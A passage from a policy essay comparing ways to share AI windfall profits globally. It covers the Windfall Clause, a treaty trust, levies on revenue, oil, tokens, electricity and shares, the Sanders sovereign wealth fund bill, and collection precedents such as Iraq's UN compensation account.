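These findings are encouraging about large pledges, but the 2020 rates are much lower and would take only about 10% of the $5 trillion company's profit. In the two-firm example, a 10% pledge would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. A clause designed to share money fairly at a tolerable cost may therefore do very little to slow a race.

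The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout could block it. This gives each firm a strong reason to join, but it might not persuade a laboratory that answers to a government.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the winner will pay. During the race, a firm has a reason to stay in the clause, because leaving would make its rivals more reckless. Once it has won, that reason is gone and payment is simply a cost. The third finding therefore shows only that firms would stay committed before any payment was due. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company with windfall profits, which would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, might be able to defeat lawsuits or intimidate officials.

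### Taxes, loopholes and delay

Many people would rather governments taxed the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that companies may be more likely to pay them. Their main reply is that a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, which is likely to be rich already. Companies can also sign a contract before any legislature is ready to act. The clause wouldn't prevent a government from taxing the same profits, and they say a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause. They suggest an independent body could decide which taxes qualify. A treaty trust's levy would be an obvious candidate.

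Avoidance is a harder problem. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay proposing a global dividend, Anna Yelizarova writes that "profits are pliable" and that companies can shift, hide or reinvest them. O'Keefe and colleagues have a good answer to the simplest version, in which a company moves profits to a subsidiary that hasn't signed. The contract can cover the whole corporate group, wherever it earns its money. A company also couldn't lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because its debt under the clause would reduce the surplus it may pay them from.

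*The Windfall Clause* also considers a company that sells its AI business to a buyer that hasn't signed. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion, of which shareholders would receive $1 trillion after payments under the clause. The sale price counts as profit, so the company would owe a share of it under the clause, and shareholders would lose by accepting less than $3 trillion. This works when the value of the business is already obvious, but a company could still sell a promising business early, when the price is too low to trigger a payment.

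Yelizarova also warns that companies could put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. A developer that spends most of its income on training larger models may report little profit for years while becoming very valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value instead, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the treatment of reinvested profits for later work. This is probably the largest gap in the formula, because developers would likely reinvest heavily during an AI race.

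Investors may also prefer companies that haven't signed, which would put the more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the donation in non-voting shares, so that a signatory could still sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would help it raise money but leave less for the public.

### What has happened since 2020

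No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest recent commitment is a fund that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced on 18 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approve. The board may then add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value reached 2.25 times the baseline, the fund's stake could grow to 9%. Anthropic says the money might go to established charities or directly to particular groups of people.

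The fund avoids two weaknesses of the clause. It would hold shares from the start instead of depending on a distant threshold, and a company can't shrink a shareholding by reporting lower profits. But Anthropic has promised much less about control. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that a nonprofit foundation would have to give away at least a set fraction of its assets every year and make its tax returns public. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The announcement also doesn't give any outside body a contractual right to be paid, as a Windfall Clause would.

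Windfall Trust has moved away from the clause. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, thinks the original version is probably insufficient and would need tighter definitions and stronger enforcement. She also considers other ways to fund a global dividend, including public stakes in AI companies and their suppliers, national taxes that feed an international fund, and a charge on large companies that automate much of their workforce. AI providers would require these companies to pay the charge before using their best models. Yelizarova admits that this would depend on providers coordinating and customers complying.

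Yelizarova proposes paying the dividend to individuals, beginning with those in the poorest communities. The essay contrasts Alaska's oil dividend, which the state can cut, with the payments the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians makes to its members from casino revenue. Members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, and tribal law protects their entitlement.

When it launched its policy catalogue, the Windfall Trust said it planned to help governments prepare for economic disruption country by country. In August 2026 it was among 14 recipients of grants worth $1 million in total, plus computing credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Its project will expand working groups on AI and the economy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and start another on international coordination, with results due in 2027. The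 grant is useful support for research on sharing AI's gains, though OpenAI, which funds it, might one day have to share its own.

### The clause and a treaty trust compared

| | Windfall Clause | Treaty trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that sign | States that join, which then compel their companies to pay |
| What triggers payment | Profit above 0.1% of GWP, with high rates only above 1% | Any covered revenue |
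| Who decides how to spend the money | The body named in the contract, perhaps with some influence for the company | Member states, under the treaty's voting rules and payout formula |
| Who can sue | The body due to receive the money, in a national court | Other members, or the trust itself, in whatever forum the treaty provides |

The different triggers greatly affect how much money is raised. In the four-state example, the trust assesses $20bn on $1,000bn of covered revenue. Suppose one company earned all that revenue and kept 20% of it as profit, a margin that O'Keefe and colleagues regard as unusually high. If the four states were the whole world, its $200bn profit would be about 0.8% of GWP. Under the clause, the company would owe 1% of the $174bn above the $26bn threshold, or $1.74bn. If ten equal companies shared the revenue, each would make a profit of $20bn, below the threshold,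 and none would owe anything. The clause would raise large sums only if a few companies came to dominate the world economy, whereas the trust's levy would raise money in more ordinary conditions.

Companies would also have more influence over a clause than over a treaty, because they can refuse to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that firms may need some say in how the money is spent, and sketch three possible recipients: a panel of experts that makes grants, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. None would give country D a vote as a state, though D's people could benefit from all three. D might do better under a treaty, but only if the treaty's voting rules and payout formula favoured D.

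The clause is easier to enforce in court than a treaty trust. If a company refuses to pay, the recipient can sue, and a national court can order the seizure of the company's assets. The other members of a treaty trust have no comparable way to collect the $6bn that state A owes. Ordinary people would have little power to sue under either arrangement. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the recipient's charter should give a watchdog the right to inspect the recipient's accounts and sue its managers. The founders of a treaty trust could copy that provision, although A would have to agree to let an outsider sue a body that it helps to run.

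## What the levy is charged on

The trust in the four-state example charges 2% of revenue, but its founders could have chosen a different *levy base*, the quantity used to calculate the charge. The Windfall Clause, for instance, uses profit, with higher rates in higher brackets. An oil producer could pay by the barrel and a data centre by the megawatt-hour. An AI company could give the trust some of its shares instead of cash.

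| Levy base | Measuring it | Avoiding it | Harm to investment | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fairly easy | Moderately hard: a company can bundle AI with other products | Stops projects with thin margins | Customers and shareholders |
| Profit | Hard, because inspectors must check every cost | Easy for multinationals | Small, if normal returns are exempt | Mostly shareholders |
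| Physical output | Easy for oil | Hard for companies, easier for governments that want to help them | Stops the least profitable oil fields | Producers if few states join, buyers if nearly all do |
| Energy used | Easy, with a meter | Moderately hard: a company can build elsewhere | Small at low rates | AI companies and their customers |
| Shares | Easy to count, hard to value before a company is listed | Moderately hard: a company can move abroad or stay small | Large if investors expect to lose a big stake | Existing shareholders |

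### Revenue and profit

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in about $10 billion in the third quarter of that year and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A 2% levy on revenue would have raised about $200 million for the quarter, while a levy on profit would have raised nothing. A profit levy might also raise nothing for some time after OpenAI became profitable, because tax systems commonly let companies deduct past losses from later profits.

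A levy on revenue, unlike one on profit, also charges companies that are losing money. This is an advantage if a company is losing money because it is spending heavily on models and data centres that will later earn large profits, since the levy then collects part of the windfall years before a profit levy would. But the company may never make a profit, in which case there is no windfall to share and the levy has only added to its losses. Nobody can be sure in advance which will happen. A treaty could reduce the damage by treating whatever a company paid in its loss-making years as an advance on a later levy on profit.

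The base also changes how much each country owes. Suppose covered firms keep 25% of their revenue as profit in state A, 15% in B and 5% in C. Their combined profit is $200bn, so a 10% levy on profit would raise $20bn, the same as the 2% levy on revenue.

| State | Covered revenue | Profit | Owed at 2% of revenue | Owed at 10% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600bn | $150bn | $12bn | $15bn |
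| B | $300bn | $45bn | $6bn | $4.5bn |
| C | $100bn | $5bn | $2bn | $0.5bn |

The revenue levy amounts to 8% of profits for A's firms and 40% for C's. That is hard to defend in a fund meant to share windfalls, because C's firms have no windfall profits. But under the profit levy A would owe another $3bn, and it already pays only half of what it owes.

A revenue levy can also stop worthwhile projects. If a project costs $99m and brings in $100m, a 2% levy on revenue turns a $1m gain into a $1m loss, while a 10% levy on profit leaves the investor with $0.9m. Manley and Yanguas Parra make the same point about fossil fuels in *How Can a Fossil Fuel Levy Cut Emissions and Finance Climate Action?*, a paper for the International Institute for Sustainable Development that compares four proposals. They write that governments tax windfall profits to raise money without deterring investment, whereas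 a charge on production makes marginal projects unviable.

However, Manley and Yanguas Parra find that production is easier to verify than profit, and that charging a levy on it brings in steadier money. Suppose oil sells at $80 a barrel and costs $50 to produce. If the price falls to $60, revenue drops by a quarter and profit by two-thirds, but a fixed charge per barrel raises as much as before if output does not fall. A poor country that has hired teachers with its national allocation would have good reason to prefer the steadier source.

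Companies can also find ways around a levy on revenue. A company that adds AI features to a $30 office subscription can claim that customers are paying $28 for the office software and $2 for the AI. A levy on every sale also penalises companies for buying from one another. Suppose an app developer sells $100 of services and pays an AI company $60 for the model behind them, and the AI company pays a cloud company $40 for computing. At a rate of 2%, the three companies owe $4 on their combined revenue of $200, while a single company that did all the work itself would owe $2. Charging only the sale to the final customer removes this problem, but it requires establishing who the final customer is.

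### Oil by the barrel

Physical output works well as the base for a levy on oil. There are far fewer oil producers than consumers, an oil field can't move to a tax haven, and many governments already meter production. Brazil collects monthly royalties of 5% to 15% of the value of production, calculated from the volume produced and a reference price. Together with extra charges on the most productive fields, these royalties raised about $18 billion in 2024.

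Those Brazilian figures come from the most detailed study of an international version. *International Oil Extraction Levy* (Santos, Jakob and colleagues, 2025), from the Ecologic Institute, estimated what a charge on the carbon dioxide (CO2) in crude oil would raise. A task force on international levies led by Barbados, France and Kenya supported the work. The charge would start in 2027 at $5 per tonne of CO2, or $2.15 a barrel, and rise by $5 a tonne each year to $45, or about $19 a barrel, in 2035.

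How much this raises depends mainly on who joins. Santos and colleagues worked through three cases:

| Who takes part | Rate per tonne in 2027 | Raised in 2027 | Raised in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-income participants | $5, rising $5 a year | $9bn | $85bn |
| Eleven participants, including the United States and China | $10, rising $10 a year | $54bn | $230bn |
| All 31 large producers | $5, rising $5 a year | $60bn | $571bn |

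The six are Australia, Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, which counts as one. Santos and colleagues chose them by income and by how ambitious their climate policies are, and call this the realistic case. The 31 producers account for 96% of world output. The middle case has twice the levy rate but also assumes that the world is giving up oil quickly, so there is less oil to charge.

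The United States met the same tests as the six, but Santos and colleagues left it out because they thought it unlikely to join under President Trump. Adding it would raise the 2035 figure from $85bn to $184bn. They call this an increase of 53–55%, which must be a slip, since the total more than doubles. The percentage fits the American share of the larger total, about 54%. The United States would therefore supply more than half the money, a little less than the 60% that A would supply to the four-state trust if it paid in full.

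The levy would do little to reduce oil use. Santos and colleagues estimate that by 2035 world output would be between 0.5% and 6% lower than without it. They assume that a 10% rise in price cuts demand by only 1.5%. This small effect limits the levy's value as climate policy, but it helps a fund because the amount of oil the levy is charged on barely shrinks. Manley and Yanguas Parra warn that governments that come to rely on the money may support more drilling to keep it coming.

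Santos and colleagues would also let each producing country keep some or all of what it collects. High-income countries would keep 50%, upper-middle-income countries 75% and low-income countries 100%. Their report gives two figures for lower-middle-income countries, 75% in the text and 100% in a chart caption. The 75% figure fits the report's totals better. If all 31 producers joined, they would together keep about 61% of the money using the 75% figure and 64% using the 100% figure, and the reported share is about 60%. With all 31, producing countries would keep $158bn in 2030 and other countries would get $106bn. With only the six participants, other countries would get $20bn in 2030 and a little over $42bn in 2035.

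Domestic retention on this scale would be costly for the four-state trust. If A and B kept half of their levies and C kept three-quarters, the trust would receive $9.5bn even if every member paid in full, compared with the $14bn it now receives with A in default. Retention would be worth the lost revenue only if it persuaded countries to join or to accept a higher rate.

### Who ends up paying for an oil levy

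The producer pays the levy but may be able to pass the cost on by charging more for oil. In the case with six participants, it mostly can't. By 2035 the levy is about $19 a barrel, yet the world price rises only from $79 to $81, because producers elsewhere pump more. Participating countries' output falls by 6% and their profits by 37%. Producers that stayed out gain 4%, a new windfall that includes up to $12bn for the United States and $9bn for Russia and Saudi Arabia.

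If every large producer joins, nobody is left to undercut the price. The levy in 2030 is then $8.60 a barrel and the price of oil rises by about $5, so buyers, including poor people, bear more than half of the levy. Santos and colleagues estimate that a $5 rise would cost households about 0.1% of their income in Ethiopia and Vietnam, 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.6% to 0.8% in Indonesia and Brazil. The hardest-hit quarter of Indonesia's poorest households would lose about 3.4%. These are upper limits because they assume that sellers pass on the whole increase and that nobody cuts back on fuel. Where a government holds fuel prices down, the treasury pays instead, and in Nigeria that would take more than 1.6% of the public budget.

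An equal payout might not make up for this. The $106bn that would go abroad in 2030 is roughly $12 per person worldwide, while someone on state D's average income of $5,000 would lose 0.3% of it, or $15. D's people would gain only if the payout formula favoured poor countries or if D produced oil itself.

Governments can also offset the levy. Many contracts with oil companies in poorer countries contain stabilisation clauses, which bar the state from raising taxes on an existing project or oblige it to cut another tax in return. Even without such a clause, a government could quietly compensate its producers with a subsidy. Other members could easily count barrels but would struggle to find out whether producers had been compensated because, as Manley and Yanguas Parra note, contracts are often secret and state-owned companies extract over half of the world's oil and gas.

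Charging the levy on consumption instead would avoid some of these difficulties. Santos and colleagues calculate that the European Union and Japan alone could cover as much oil with a consumption levy as the six participants could with an extraction levy. To match the extraction levy with eleven participants, a consumption levy would need seven, all of them rich and none of them the United States or China. However, voters would see the charge at the petrol pump. Most of these countries also price carbon already, so drivers might pay twice for the same emissions.

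### Two other carbon charges

*The Climate Damages Tax* (2024), a guide by the campaign group Stamp Out Poverty, proposes a broader levy, charged on each tonne of coal, barrel of oil and cubic metre of gas. It would begin in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, at the same $5 per tonne of CO2 and rise by $5 a year. According to Mother Jones (2024), a tax starting in 2024 would have raised $900bn by 2030, or nearly $130bn a year on average. The international fund for loss and damage from climate change would have received $720bn, and the countries collecting the tax would have kept $180bn. OECD governments did not adopt the tax in time for it to start in 2024.

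The Climate Damages Tax would give other countries a much larger share than the Ecologic design, since rich producers would keep 20% instead of 50%. Governments would probably also be less willing to pass it. Both designs have the weakness that a producer outside the scheme pays nothing and may profit from the higher price.

The draft *Multilateral Carbon Tax Treaty (MCTT)* (2024), which the Institute of Development Studies published for discussion, would oblige its members to tax the carbon in fossil fuels. The country that extracts the fuel has the first right to tax it. If that country declines, the right passes to the country that refines the fuel, and then to the country that consumes it. The treaty sets a minimum rate but no maximum, and poorer countries have a lower schedule. Manley and Yanguas Parra put the proposed range at $20 to $80 a tonne by 2030. Only the upper part of that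 range is well above the Ecologic levy, which would be $20 a tonne in 2030, and the Climate Damages Tax, which would have reached $35 by then if it had started in 2024.

This order of rights gives an exporter a strong reason to take part. If country A exports oil and refuses to tax it, country B can tax the same oil on arrival and keep the money, so A's producers face the charge whether A joins or not. But this incentive works only if enough importers belong to the treaty, and it doesn't apply to oil that A burns at home. Manley and Yanguas Parra add that importers would have to give up their own carbon taxes on fuel that the exporter had already taxed, which some would resist.

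The same principle could apply to AI. If a company's home country didn't charge it, the countries where its customers live could. They would need a way to charge AI where people use it.

### AI by the token

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually bill by the token. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues favour is a percentage added to that bill, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens is ten cents. The AI company would pay it to the country where the customer is, wherever the servers are. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt, and so would sales between businesses.

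Despite its name, the token tax is closer to a revenue levy than to a charge on physical output, but the two differ in which country owes the money. Suppose all $1,000bn of covered revenue in the four-state example came from AI, and people in each state spent on AI in proportion to national income.

| State | Owed where companies are based | Owed where customers are |
|---|---|---|
| A | $12bn | $13.8bn |
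| B | $6bn | $3.1bn |
| C | $2bn | $1.5bn |
| D | $0 | $1.5bn |

D, which owed nothing before, now owes $1.5bn, as much as C. D would keep that money if it ran its own token tax, but here it must pay it into a shared trust. The cost would probably fall on D's own users, since Irwin and colleagues expect companies to pass at least some of it on to customers, and worry that people who can barely afford AI would stop using it.

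To stop companies from under-reporting, Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages, each for use if the one before it fails:

1. Black-box audit. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own record of the tokens, and the tax office compares this with the AI company's figures. Nobody needs to see inside the model.
2. Norm rate. The tax office charges a standard amount for that type of model, using data on average use. Norway has taxed oil companies in a similar way. The rates could vary by language, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.
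3. White-box audit. The law requires the AI company to show an outside auditor how the model produced its output. This is the last resort because it exposes trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the technical problems in the first two stages are unsolved, so for now the tax would depend on the third. A company can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, or secretly swap in a cheaper model. Models also produce reasoning that customers never see, which makes the true token count harder to check. Some companies own both the model and the servers, so their records would not provide an independent check. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless rate the token tax as highly auditable, which seems generous.

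But a percentage tax may not need most of this machinery. The tax office has to know what customers paid, and customers have invoices and bank records. It would need a reliable token count mainly if it charged a fixed sum per token.

The more serious gaps are in what the tax covers. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers gets no bill to add a percentage to. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but both are still research projects. The provider of a free chatbot funded by advertising would also owe nothing. The exemption for sales to businesses prevents double charging, but it also leaves out some of the uses that worry Irwin and colleagues most. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would be buying tokens as a business, and its clients would be buying accounts rather than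 tokens, so possibly nobody would owe the tax.

Irwin and colleagues reply to several other objections:

- *It would slow innovation or drive companies abroad.* They answer that small firms would be exempt and that the rate could start low and rise only once AI profits became very large. Moving the head office wouldn't help a company either, because the tax follows the customer.
- *Cheap AI spreads further and does more good.* This is an application of Jevons' paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. They would delay the tax until AI was transforming the economy.
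- *The United States or China would block it.* When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. They think a group of countries acting together would be harder to bully, as the EU was when it passed its privacy and AI laws.
- *Administration would be expensive.* They expect the cost to be small next to the tax revenue that automation could destroy.

The reply about American retaliation is the least reassuring, since a law on privacy doesn't send an annual bill to foreign companies.

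Some would prefer to tax computing operations, or FLOPs, which are easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that if a company halved the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax would fall by half even though the tokens would displace just as much human work. They say a token tax would stay the same, which is true of a fixed charge per token. But they propose a percentage of the bill, so their tax would also fall by half if competition halved the price of tokens.

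### Electricity

A charge on electricity would be simpler still. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 megawatts for 8,760 hours). A charge of $3 per megawatt-hour would come to about $26 million.

A charge of $3 per megawatt-hour would raise very little from a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars to build and fill with chips. A 2% levy on revenue would raise $800 million a year from OpenAI if its sales continued at their third-quarter level. If a company with those sales used two gigawatts of power, the electricity charge would have to be about $46 per megawatt-hour to raise as much. At $3, the trust would collect its full $20bn only if data centres used about 6.7 billion megawatt-hours a year, well above the total electricity consumption of the United States.

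Electricity is an attractive base for the levy because data centres' use of it is already metered. A company can't easily hide that use, and it can't transfer it to an affiliate on paper. It could generate its own power off the grid, but a treaty could require a meter there too. The greater risk is that companies would build their next data centre in a country outside the trust. A levy of $3 would rarely make that worthwhile, but one of $46 might.

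The charge would also need a definition of an AI data centre, since hospitals and banks run large computers as well. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill before the US Senate, offers one. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Adjacent sites under common control count as one, so an owner couldn't avoid the charge by dividing a site.

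Even with a good definition, electricity use is a poor measure of who has received a windfall. A company that trains a model nobody buys would owe as much as one that uses the same amount of electricity on a model that earns billions. More efficient chips would reduce the charge without reducing profits. The money would also come from wherever the servers are, which may be neither where the company is based nor where its customers live. A low electricity charge couldn't be the trust's main source of income, but it could serve as a backstop, since data on power use would help inspectors spot companies that report suspiciously little revenue.

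### Shares in AI companies

If the trust held a stake in the company, it would own part of whatever the company turned out to be worth, and wouldn't need to measure revenue, profit or power use. This suits companies such as OpenAI, which investors value very highly although it loses money. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put its value at $850 billion in June. A 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion, or more than 50 years of a 2% levy at OpenAI's current revenue. But the trust would receive no money from the stake until it sold shares or the company paid a dividend.

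The Senate bill, which the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to take shares. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on companies, payable in newly issued stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the US Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a claim on the company. If the company later gave ten new shares to its employees, it would owe the Treasury ten more.

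The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in that much every two days. Because the test uses receipts, it would cover companies that make a loss. Companies that also do other business, such as web search or online shopping, would first have to split off the AI part, within 90 days.

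A national fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this would come to over $1,000 for every American. That matches 5% of $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, but the fund may not have the cash to pay it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI firms aren't profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts US AI investment in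 2026 at close to $600 billion. Companies could hardly pay that much in dividends and keep investing at that rate.

OpenAI has suggested a much milder approach. In a policy paper earlier in 2026, it proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated 5% of the equity of each leading AI company. Sanders' estimate implies that the companies under the bill are worth about $14 trillion. If they all gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion, and paying out 5% of the fund would give each American about $100. The actual sum would be smaller, because Altman's idea covers only the leading companies.

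### Objections to public stakes

A government that owns half of an AI company also has to regulate it. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who argues the government can't be neutral towards a company that it also taxes, investigates and buys from. Small stakes create the same conflict of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this is part of the appeal for the companies, which may want protection from regulation and from Chinese competitors.

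Under Sanders' plan, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. On paper, this control deals with the temptation better than a passive stake would. But the commission would have its own conflict of interest, because holding a company back for safety might shrink the payments that voters had come to expect.

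The threshold could do more damage than the rate. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but one with $201 million would give up half its equity. A start-up approaching the line would have a strong incentive to stop growing or sell itself to a foreign buyer. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the test would probably apply to many firms besides the industry's leaders. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists several rules against avoidance. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report it to the tax office, and a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. These rules might well stop companies from hiding or leaving, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to found a company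 in the United States.

The same summary is only partly right that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government wouldn't lose money it had invested, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but if share prices halved, so would the fund and the annual payment. A trust that relied on shares would therefore need a large reserve, or a payout based on an average of several years.

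DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that the public already owned, whereas the bill would take property from shareholders. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill in court as unconstitutional. Voluntary gifts of shares would avoid that problem, but companies could then choose how much to give and what to ask for in return.

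### Why the share plans are national

Both plans would pay only Americans, which fits poorly with the Sanders bill's reasoning. Its findings attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity", which is close to the contribution argument for sharing AI revenue worldwide. The reasons for paying only Americans are mostly practical. Congress can order American companies to issue shares, while no international body can. American voters also elect the senators who would have to pass the bill.

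A treaty trust could get shares only if A's legislature took them and passed them on. It would do better to ask for non-voting shares, because A would be very unlikely to let C and D help run its most important companies. Shares would also bring in little at first. If A's covered firms were worth $4 trillion, a one-time transfer of 2% would be worth $80bn, but at a dividend of 1% it would bring in only $0.8bn a year, while the revenue levy should bring in $12bn a year from the same firms. Shares would be a sensible supplement to the levy because the trust would benefit if the firms became far more valuable, but D couldn't rely on them to fund its clinics in the meantime.

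Neither American plan is close to becoming law. Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving the public a stake, and Axios described the stakes under discussion as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted in late August that the White House had published no details as of July.

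## Collecting the levy and getting large payers to stay

State A owes the trust $12bn a year and pays $6bn. The trust could change how it collects the levy, but every method depends on governments at some stage, and State A's government saves several billion dollars a year by underpaying.

### Ways to collect

The trust could bill companies directly, or states could collect the levy and keep a fee. A third option is to require companies to receive their sales revenue through an account from which the trust takes its share.

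Direct billing would keep the money out of A's treasury. The closest design is a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which governments have been negotiating at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. According to the IMO's guide to the scheme, each ship would report its fuel's emissions every year, a central registry would record whether it had met its targets, and any payments would go to an international fund. Governments would still enforce the scheme. The country where a ship is registered would have to make it comply, and any country where it docked could inspect it.

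This works for ships because they have to enter foreign ports. An owner who registers a ship in a lax country still faces inspectors in Rotterdam or Singapore. But an AI company can serve customers in B without sending anything there that an inspector could detain. B could order its banks to withhold payments to companies that are behind on the levy, but then B's government would be collecting it. A could also forbid its companies to pay a foreign body.

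European Union members collect customs duties on imports from outside the Union. According to the European Commission, they keep 25% of what they collect in the years 2021 to 2027 and pass the rest to the EU budget. The Bulgarian Ministry of Finance's *Own Resources System* gives the legal basis as a 2020 Council decision, which describes the 25% as compensation for administrative costs. But EU Monitor notes that members receive this flat rate whatever they spend on collection. A country with a busy port and an efficient customs service may therefore keep more than it spends.

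Customs duties supplied 14% of the EU's €149.81bn of regular revenue in 2025, according to the Council of the EU, or about €21bn. If that excludes the quarter that member states keep as a fee, they kept about €7bn. A 2025 proposal would lower the fee to 10% because, according to a Council document, the current rate keeps a high share of the money out of the EU's budget.

If every member paid in full, the four-state trust would receive $15bn with a 25% fee and $18bn with a 10% fee. Some fee is probably still worth paying, because tax inspectors cost money and a state that has to pass on everything it collects has little reason to chase a company that under-reports its sales. The European Commission can also inspect how members collect the duties. A trust would need a similar right, so A would have to let foreign auditors examine its tax office's work.

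### Iraq's oil account

The trust would have the most control if sales revenue went into an account before reaching the seller. The UN ran such an account for Iraq's oil.

In 1991, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for the damage from its August 1990 invasion of Kuwait and created the UN Compensation Commission to pay the victims from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022) sets out how that share changed.

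| Period | Share of oil export revenue owed to the fund |
|---|---|
| 1991 to 2000 | 30% |
| 2000 to 2003 | 25% |
| 2003 to 2014 | 5% |
| 2015 to 2017 | Payments postponed |
| 2018 | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2020 until the last payment | 3% |

The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) received about 2.7 million claims, worth $352bn in total, and awarded $52.4bn to about 1.5 million claimants. It made the last payment on 13 January 2022. In a press release on its final session, the UNCC (2022) announced that it had returned the remaining balance to Iraq and would close on 31 December 2022. Running it for three decades cost $426m, or 0.81% of the awards.

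Iraq seems to have paid about two-thirds of the money in the years when it owed 5% or less. Gaffey's figures for the payment rounds before the 2003 cut add up to roughly $17bn, which leaves about $35bn for the later years. Sanctions kept Iraq from exporting oil until December 1996 and restricted its sales after that, so the 30% levy raised less than it would have from unrestricted exports.

In 2014, when Iraq was fighting Islamic State, the Commission also agreed to its request to postpone payments for a year, with Kuwait's support. The Commission granted two more postponements, and payments resumed after three years. Germany's reparations under the 1930 settlement, by contrast, ended in a moratorium. A windfall trust could use a similar postponement rule for a member in real difficulty, though member A, with an average income of $60,000, would struggle to qualify.

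The account itself has a much worse record. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil if the buyers paid into an escrow account, which a third party controls and may use only for agreed purposes. The UN approved the price, but Iraq chose the buyers. According to *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005), the report of an independent inquiry, Iraq used this choice to make buyers pay a surcharge on top of the official price from the autumn of 2000, generally 10 to 30 cents a barrel. Buyers paid it into Iraqi-controlled bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon, or in cash to Iraqi embassies. Iraq collected $229m in surcharges over two years, while oil sales over the whole programme came to $64.2bn.

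Iraq made far more from the spending side. It used the account to buy $34.5bn of food, medicine and other goods, and from mid-2000 it generally required suppliers to pay it back 10%. Suppliers often recovered the cost by raising their prices. For goods worth $100, a supplier might charge the UN account $110 and secretly return $10 to Iraq. Together with inflated transport fees, these kickbacks came to more than $1.5bn, and much of that money came from the account the UN was responsible for overseeing.

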